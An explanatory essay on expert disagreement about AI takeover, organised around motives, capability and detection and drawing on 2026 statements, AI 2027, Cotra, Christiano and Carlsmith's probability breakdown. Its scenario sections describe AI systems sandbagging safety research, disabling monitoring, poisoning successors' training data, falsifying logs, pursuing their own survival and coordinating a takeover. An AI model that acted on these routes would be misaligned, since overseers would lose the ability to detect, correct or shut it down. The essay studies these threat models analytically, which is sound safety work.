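# Cruxes in the disagreement about AI takeover: detection, capability and motives

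## What an AI takeover scenario is and why people disagree about it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain control over decisions that matter to humanity, against people's wishes, and people cannot take it back. A takeover scenario describes which systems could do this, what their goals would be, what they would do, and why nobody would stop them. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) traces the worry back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Informed people still give very different odds. In one forecasting exercise, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 20% in a group worried about AI and 0.12% in a group of sceptics.

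### What counts as a takeover

Each part of the definition excludes some cases. An incident that engineers undo within a week is not lasting. A runaway process in one company's data centre does not determine anything that matters to humanity, at least not yet. And if people hand a decision to a machine, are content with the result and could still reverse it, they have not lost anything against their wishes.

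Under this definition, a takeover could leave everyone alive. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if a person used AI to help design a pathogen. The probability of extinction and the probability of takeover are therefore separate quantities, although people often quote an estimate of one as if it were an estimate of the other.

Official documents mostly use a broader term, loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to shape, applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold: humans "losing the ability to reliably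 direct, modify, or shut down a model". One company's inability to reliably shut down a single model could meet that definition while falling far short of a takeover. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for a common, clear definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries, and did not find one.

Scenarios also differ in how people lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both scenarios in which people passively cede control and scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine it. Most takeover scenarios are active. The passive kind counts as a takeover in the sense used here only if people later object and find that they cannot regain the control they gave away.

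Misuse differs from takeover in that a person decides on the harm and uses AI to carry it out, as when a criminal group uses a model to write malware. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a malfunction and discuss malicious use in a separate chapter. The two can overlap, because someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it, or might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A workable test is who holds control at the end. If a general uses AI agents to seize a government, that is misuse, however complete the seizure, because a human gives the orders afterwards. If the agents also stop obeying the general and nobody can recall them, it is a takeover that a human started.

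### How training can produce aims that nobody intended

The case for taking such scenarios seriously begins with the fact that developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training algorithm changes the weights whenever the output falls short of some target.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed in an enormous quantity of text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the next prediction slightly better. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which encodes a lot of information about the world and can continue almost any text, but which developers have not yet shaped for a particular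 job.

The second stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each attempt is scored. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers repeat this at scale, then connect the model to software that lets it work as an agent, which is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools, with little human input.

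A model's grade in training depends on what it does, but its developers care about what it is trying to do. Two different aims that lead to the same behaviour during training earn the same score, so training does not favour the one the developers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

One problem is that the score is a poor stand-in for the goal. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make it right more often. The evaluators wanted correct answers but could reward only answers that looked correct to them.

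The other can happen even when the score is fine. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's training record which it had learned.

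A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Reward hacking is a narrower term for getting a high score on a task by means the task-setter did not intend. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence suggesting that more capable systems find more ways to hack their rewards. These terms do not imply that a system is conscious or feels anything. Saying that an agent has an aim means only that its behaviour steers towards some result across different circumstances.

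The game agent's unintended aim was to reach a corner of a level, which threatened nobody. We need a separate argument to establish whether training could also produce aims that give a system reason to take control from people. Informed people disagree about whether it could, and this is one of several points of disagreement about takeover.

### Cruxes, and the three questions

A crux is a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Suppose a couple disagree about buying a used car. She is against it because she thinks the gearbox is failing, but she would buy the car if a mechanic told her the gearbox was sound, so the gearbox is her crux. She also dislikes the colour, but that isn't a crux because a different colour would not change her answer. If he would also refuse a car with a bad gearbox, they share the crux, and a mechanic will settle the argument.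 If he would buy the car whatever the state of its gearbox because he starts a new job on Monday, the mechanic can change only her mind.

Arguments about AI takeover often go wrong because one person offers evidence on a point the other never relied on. Most of the points that matter fall under three questions.

- **Motives.** Would AI systems have aims that give them reason to take control?
- **Capability.** Could they take it and keep it, against people and other AI systems that resist?
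- **Detection.** Would anyone notice in time, and then be able and willing to act?

Bengio and colleagues use a similar division. They hold that a loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. They count evading oversight as one of the capabilities. Treating detection as a separate question is helpful because some people who find catastrophe implausible base their view on monitoring, and others on the claim that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities.

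Whether an AI could take over depends on its motives, its capabilities and whether people detect and stop it. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". This was alarming as a statement of intent, but the chatbot had no evident means of carrying it out. Another system could be excellent at breaking into computers but have no use for control over anything beyond its task. A system that was both able and willing to take over might still fail because an engineer saw what it was doing and cut off its computing power. Detection would not be enough, however, if the system had already copied itself elsewhere or if the company in charge would not switch off a product it depended on.

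The three questions are also connected, so a person who changes their answer to one may have to revisit the other two. A system that is better at planning may also be better at concealment, so a gain in capability can make detection harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are taking a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about motives.

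### The spread of views in 2026

The disagreement became front-page news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his warning about systems that would soon "acquire real power and resources".

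Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers inside the companies can see the hazards and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

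Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Of the possibility that AI could kill all humans, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. (Veiga credits the 10% figure to Coxon, but the post that Stanciuc quotes is Hubinger's.) Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low. The two statements are compatible because the estimate concerns systems that companies may build over the coming decade. It is a personal judgement about extinction, and we can't tell from the number alone how much of it comes from his view of motives, capability or detection.

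The exchange came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added his own forecast of how soon AI agents might take over the internet.

Those who were unpersuaded had different reasons. Franzen (2026), writing as a technology journalist in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, makes a claim about motives: he believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. On capability, he adds that people would have many tools to fight back with, including comparably powerful AI systems. He worries more about humans using AI to hurt and oppress people. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that the arguments of those who predict doom deserve much more scrutiny. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), he and the host discuss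 whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. In CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon specialist in AI security takes a position between the camps, saying that the risk is real but the dire warnings are misplaced.

A person can put misuse first without thinking takeover is unlikely. They could accept Hubinger's figure and still think misuse is more likely, will happen sooner, or is easier to address.

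*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent picture of what specialists worry about. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Among other things, the experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years.

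| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. About twice that share chose the most frequently chosen risk, but almost three quarters of the panel did not.

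The list has no entry for takeover. "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI as a tool, so the most common choice was a form of misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes through misuse, misalignment or accident. Misalignment had its own entry, and the experts gave it a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, and a chance eight percentage points higher if they carry on as they are. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, which is far short of extinction, so these percentages cannot be compared with Hubinger's.

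Saeri and colleagues also caution that their panel consisted of AI-risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a good track record do. The panel's typical severity ratings were fairly close together, but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks such as misalignment, where there is no historical record to base a guess on.

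## Stating a takeover scenario precisely

Some of the gap between people's estimates exists only because they have put numbers on different events. Someone who hears "AI could take over by 2030" may picture a swarm of agents quietly running an AI company. Someone else may picture robots patrolling the streets. They will give different odds even if they agree about everything AI systems will do over the next four years. A scenario is ready to argue about once it answers five questions:

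1. Which systems act?
2. What do they gain control of?
3. By what route do they gain it?
4. By what date?
5. What would count as failure, so that everyone could agree that the scenario had not come true?

### How an open question becomes a false disagreement

"AI" covers both the chatbot on a phone and the unreleased system that a company uses to build its next model. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Anthropic had been using the best publicly available model internally since February, so outsiders were judging AI by something about six months old. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, said that people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system of the day turned on them at once, but that the systems of a later, far more automated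 world would quite likely succeed if they all tried. He could be quoted on either side of a debate about whether "AI" could take over if the debate didn't specify which systems it meant.

What the agents control matters just as much. An AI company is a much smaller target than a national government, and a person can think agents could seize a company but not a government. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, agrees that agents hacking companies warrant serious concern but doubts that such events lead to rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force. He can accept that agents could soon run an AI company from the inside without changing his conclusion.

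When a takeover scenario doesn't state its route, many people assume an escape, in which the system copies itself out of its data centre and hides on the internet. A sceptic may reply that engineers would notice and cut the connection. That is a good objection to an escape, but it doesn't apply if the system stays where it is, as it does in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. *AI 2027* treats escape as possible but not the most likely course, since the company running the system would eventually notice and the system would probably lose more than it gained.

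The dates in a takeover scenario can be wrong in several ways. In November 2026, Christiano said in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reported the figure the following day. A day later, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reported it alongside his estimate, from lectures in Toronto, of close to 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

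The length of the period explains only part of the gap between these two numbers. A constant risk of 10% a year adds up to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three years. Reaching 50% in that time would take a yearly risk of about 21%. The rest of the gap must come from the condition, from a risk that rises over time, or from both. Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk would itself be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, but gives no time span. Readers who remember only "10%" and "50%" could mistake these figures for conflicting views, though both are Christiano's.

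A single forecast year can also mean different things, such as the most likely year or the median. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and that their median dates were later. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 20% and 2029 15%, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the total does not pass 50% until then. This person would not be badly wrong if 2027 went by without such a system.

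Agreeing in advance on what would count as failure prevents people from claiming that a scenario fits any outcome. Suppose agents run part of a company's network for nine days before engineers remove them. Someone who predicted a takeover may call this its opening stage, while a sceptic may call it proof that the safeguards work. If they had agreed beforehand that the scenario fails when the company regains control of its machines, they would both count it as failed. They might still disagree about what the next group of agents will do, but that would be a separate forecast with its own date.

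### AI 2027: the company catches its system

*AI 2027* answers the five questions in unusual detail because its forecasters were frustrated by how vague most claims about the future are. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race, two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, so the group gets through roughly a year of work every week.

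Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable claims, rewarded looking honest as much as being honest. As a result, it cares about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the company's rules roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. It doesn't need to break out of the data centre, because OpenBrain trusts it more every month and has given it the job of designing its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead.

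Then OpenBrain catches it. An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when random noise is added to their workings, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes of its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the decision goes to a committee of company leaders and government officials. All the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause might give China the lead.

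In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and within months Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while its Chinese counterpart makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries give their AI systems special zones full of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace deal under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people believe it serves everyone. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

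The "slowdown" ending begins with a 6–4 vote the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers isolate several earlier versions and question each of them about the same past work. Because the versions cannot coordinate a story, they contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English and so cannot plot much without somebody noticing. The safer design is less capable, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The slowdown also leaves a small group of executives and officials in charge of very powerful systems, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world. Doing so with obedient AIs would be misuse rather than an AI takeover.

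The scheming AI is detected in both endings. The same ten people see the same evidence, and changing two of their votes changes the outcome. So someone who says "we would catch a scheming AI" disagrees with this scenario only if they also think we would stop using it. The forecasters were being fairly generous in assuming detection, since they thought it very plausible that nobody would catch such a system at all.

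The race ending also needs two dates. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the killing comes two and a half years later. In between, the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and the people who warned of disaster are mocked. The absence of disaster so far therefore can't count as a failure of this scenario, which includes a long period without one. The scenario would fail if Agent-4 were shut down before it finished Agent-5, as in the slowdown ending, or if there were evidence that a system of this strength had no aims of its own to hide.

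Changing one answer can produce a different story. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind, and considers an Agent-4 that may resist being shut down. Readers who found *AI 2027* implausible because one company was so far ahead would not have that objection to this version.

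### Cotra's route: a hidden deployment inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra's takeover scenario also begins in an AI company, but it doesn't require anyone there to ignore a warning. Cotra was one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. She described what she had learned from it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), and over the following days she explained how something similar could grow into a takeover.

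The scenario starts with a rogue deployment, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". In its June 2026 progress report, based on access to the most capable internal models at four leading companies, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not yet hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

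In her September interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra described how such a deployment might come about. Some agents have a task they cannot complete honestly. They get an employee's permissions, start new agents with the monitoring turned off, and tell them to find ways to cheat. There might be a hundred of these new agents, or ten thousand, using a small share of the company's computing power. At this stage they are not trying to take over the world, only to help other agents get a good score. But no person launched them, so no person has set them a budget or is waiting for their results.

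The company trains new models every few weeks. The rogue agents could contact each new model and tell it how to join them. With deeper access, they could tamper with its training data to make it loyal from the start. Each generation would be better at hiding and extending the rogue deployment, and Cotra thinks the group could evolve to pursue its own survival as an end in itself. The group would also compromise the company's monitoring systems. As the company handed more of its research and operations to AI, the group would come to run the company and shape every later system. By then governments and militaries may depend on those systems, which would let the group seize hard power, meaning control over weapons, industry and other physical means of coercion.

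Cotra worries more about rogue agents inside a leading company, where the computing power and the newest models already are, though she does not rule out rogue agents elsewhere on the internet. Her scenario does not require especially fast AI progress. Rapid progress would help the swarm by making everything around it more chaotic, but a swarm with a secure foothold could wait. She finds it far from obvious that people would catch the swarm just because the process took twice as long.

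The early steps of this route are much more definite than the last one. Steckler quotes her sentence about hard power and points out that AI would need some combination of three approaches: taking over weapons that militaries already have, building its own, and getting armed forces to stand down through threats or persuasion. These require quite different abilities. A reader who is sure that no swarm could commandeer an army's helicopters has ruled out only part of the first approach, and may not have considered whether one could gain control of nuclear weapons and use them as a threat.

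### The misreading of Cotra's date

Almost none of this was in the post Cotra published on 28 August. In that version she wrote that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She then forecast extremely rapid advances in capabilities over the next six months and said she was not sure there would be another warning shot, meaning a harmful but recoverable incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives.

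On a quick reading, AI had covered half the distance in six months and would presumably cover the other half by the end of February. Readers therefore thought Cotra was predicting a takeover within six months. One asked what the mechanism would be, listed candidates ranging from superhuman nanotechnology to a sudden robot coup, and observed that most of them would not be available in that time. The objection was reasonable, but Cotra had not meant to make that prediction. The misunderstanding was partly the post's fault, because it gave a period of six months and an endpoint of takeover without explaining how the two were related.

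She added a clarification the next day and expanded the passage the day after. The new wording, which Platformer quoted, describes the takeover as "routing through first taking over the AI company itself". She now wrote that the most advanced agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months". She gave no date for a takeover, writing only that it "seems plausible this could spiral all the way to a takeover".

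Her forecast is therefore about an ability, and about the opening step of the route. Agents could acquire the ability and never use it, or use it and lose everything they gained the same day because an engineer noticed an unusual computing bill. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she said that if agents could not already do this, they quite likely would be able to within six months, unless companies' security improved dramatically. Someone could accept all of that and still find a takeover by February 2027 absurd. The "50%" was her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved, on a scale she did not define, rather than a probability.

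### Christiano's route: a world that people no longer follow

The takeover scenario in Christiano's 2023 talk begins with AI working well. Before anything goes wrong, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most financial trades. They would also fight any war that broke out. Christiano did not know how far off this world was, but noted that steady doubling would bring it sooner than people might expect. If AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would grow from billions of dollars to trillions in about ten years, because ten doublings make a roughly thousandfold increase.

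In Christiano's scenario, people understand less and less of what goes on around them. He said that he already doesn't understand how an Amazon warehouse works, but he trusts that somebody had reasons for setting it up that way. In the scenario, there may be no such person. Developers can't follow an AI system's decisions, so they score it on the results of its actions. Human inspectors can't keep up either, so AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems.

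Christiano did not think any of this was bad in itself. Even in the futures he considered good, AI systems eventually become able to take over if they all act together, but they don't want to.

He gave two reasons why they might. One starts with reward hacking. A system that wants a high score could flatter the person judging it, or write code that fools the tests. As people check more carefully, it could falsify logs or compromise a server so that nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. In the extreme case, the surest way to protect a high score is to make sure no human can ever lower it. Developers would penalise the small offences they caught, but Christiano thought it unclear whether this would teach the systems to behave, or to misbehave only when nobody would be able to correct them.

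The other reason involves a schemer, a system that behaves well for now in order to pursue a hidden long-term aim later. The aim could be arbitrary, such as the system's own survival. The system would do well in training so that training would not change this aim, and would take control if it ever could. Christiano put the chance of outcomes like these in the tens of percent and did not call them very likely.

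Many other systems would stop or report a single misbehaving system, but many systems might have the same reason to misbehave at the same time. Christiano compared this to a revolt. Suppose there are a hundred AI systems and a takeover succeeds only if sixty join in. A system that expects ten others to join does best by behaving, and one that expects eighty does best by joining. Either pattern sustains itself once established. Now suppose a war distracts people and weakens their control, so that twenty systems are enough. A few early defections could then persuade the rest that it was time to join. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each system is responding to what it expects the others to do.

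By then, people could not easily reverse course. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano had imagined delegating the world's work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Humans would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. A gradual, mostly voluntary handover could therefore still end in a takeover.

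Christiano expected that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear before a takeover, so a lack of such evidence would count against the scenario. He also saw that developers could spoil this evidence by training systems not to repeat each small failure, because the systems may learn that only a very large offence is worth attempting. A period without failures after such training would be hard to interpret.

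Christiano has since described a faster route, so his name alone no longer identifies a scenario. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström 2026) summarises the version from the November 2026 interview. A rogue swarm inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. This route begins much like Cotra's and does not require a world in which AI already does most of the work. An argument that the economy will take decades to automate is therefore a serious objection to his 2023 scenario but only a weak one to the 2026 scenario.

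The routes also differ in what would stop them. A thorough search of a company's computers could stop Cotra's route early. In *AI 2027*, the committee already has worrying evidence and needs to act on it. More monitoring would help much less in Christiano's 2023 world if the monitors are AI systems with the same reason to join the takeover.

| Route | Motives | Capability | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
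| *AI 2027*, race ending | Agent-4 wants to keep growing and doing research, and builds a successor to protect it | AI research far beyond human level, then superhuman skill in politics, industry and weapons design | Agent-4 fails to hide at first. After the vote, it and its successor must keep decisive evidence from people for years |
| Cotra, August 2026 | Wanting to cheat on a task is enough to begin. Later the swarm must want to preserve and extend itself | Enough hacking skill to start unmonitored agents. Newer models supply the abilities for later steps, including some way to seize hard power | The swarm must stay hidden inside one company from its first foothold until it controls the company |
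| Christiano, 2023 | Many systems must have a reason to take control at the same time, such as protecting their scores or pursuing hidden aims | The systems must be able to do most of the world's work, including its policing and fighting, and to overpower people by acting together | No shared secret plan. Systems behave well while takeover is impossible, and people understand too little to see the change coming |

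## Splitting the scenario into steps and finding where two people part

Two people can agree on every detail of a takeover scenario and still give odds that differ by a factor of 100. To find out why, they can break the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each one and compare their estimates. The estimates will be rough, but unlike a single estimate for the whole scenario, they show the two people where to start arguing.

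### Multiplying conditional steps

The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, where each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. In Cotra's route, for example, rogue agents start a hidden deployment and later take control of the company that hosts them. The probability needed for the later step is the chance that agents take control of a company where a hidden deployment is already running undetected. Security in such a company is probably worse than average, so this probability should be higher than the one for AI companies in general.

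The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. His estimate concerned what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people.

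His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 possible futures remain if we count only those in which every premise so far is true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: by 2070, people can build APS systems at a cost they can afford | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
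| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
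| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product is about 5%. The probability of a takeover, rather than of a catastrophe, is the 5.4% one row earlier. The catastrophe premise is mostly a moral question about whether a future run by such systems would be much worse than one run by people. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the separate premises.

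He asked readers not to put much weight on any of this. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had a general concern that the argument described "a very specific way things could go", and that forecasts of this type usually turn out wrong. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

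His reasons are more useful than his numbers. On alignment difficulty, he thought building a fully aligned system would be very hard, but training away most of the power-seeking that developers can observe might not be. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. On high-impact failures, he expected quite a few warning shots first, so the premise holds only if people fail to respond to them adequately. On disempowerment, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

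None of the six rows is about detection. Whether people notice a problem affects whether they deploy a misaligned system, learn from warning shots and regain control after a failure, so Carlsmith's view of detection is spread over three premises. Someone who mainly disagrees with him about detection would have to change all three numbers, and could easily change only one. Dividing the scenario into questions about motives, capability and detection suits that person better, because detection is then a separate question.

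The table is also dated. Companies now build and sell agents on a large scale, and someone who considers feasibility and incentives settled can set both to 100%. The other four numbers then multiply to 9.9%, nearly double the original total. But they also have to reconsider those four numbers, which may depend on when the systems arrive. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, for example, covered all the dates between 2021 and 2070 at which such systems might arrive, and an early arrival leaves less time to solve the problem.

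### What other people made of the same premises

Twelve reviewers commented on the argument, and most of them gave their own probabilities for all six premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%. Six gave 2% or less, and the other six gave 3.5% or more.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total. He put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, and wanted a stronger positive argument that capable systems would seek power at all. At the high end, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, gave every premise at least 75%. His numbers multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he distrusted the multiplication.

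Splitting the scenario into steps can also reveal disagreement between reviewers whose totals match. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but thought high-impact failures were 95% likely if the earlier premises held. The anonymous reviewer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%. If they learned that such systems had arrived, Wallace's total would rise roughly tenfold, while the anonymous reviewer's would barely change.

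In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on world events, how likely the premises were. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results. The superforecasters worked first alone, then on a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and made their final updates in May. These are the medians of their final forecasts.

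| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' estimate in the bottom row is lower because they thought people would nearly always contain the damage, even though they also thought people were more likely to build these systems and more likely to find them hard to align.

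Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust a forecasting record on questions about the distant future. He was especially reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he considered more a matter of philosophy than of forecasting. But he took the exercise as evidence that superforecasters tend to give lower estimates than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth, and said that this and other outside evidence had made him more sceptical of his own view.

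### Three ways a product can mislead

The most common complaint about Carlsmith's method is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low number whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest overall estimate, explained the arithmetic in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each step will give numbers around 50%, so the product after n steps will be around 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% came more from this effect than from anything about AI.

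The fallacy also affected Soares's own estimates. For a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then made quick estimates for all six premises, he got 69%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked for the overall probability. The fallacy may not explain all of that difference, because each median can come from a different person and their product need not match anybody's view.

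Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require many things to go right. One example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and, soon afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who doesn't split this prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities will overestimate how likely it is. Splitting a scenario into many steps can exaggerate the conditions it depends on, but using only a few can hide some of them. His own three-premise version also gave about 5%, though he admitted that this was weak support because he had grown used to his original numbers.

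My reading of the exchange is that no rule can settle the right number of steps. A useful check is to estimate the overall probability directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong, and the person has to work out which.

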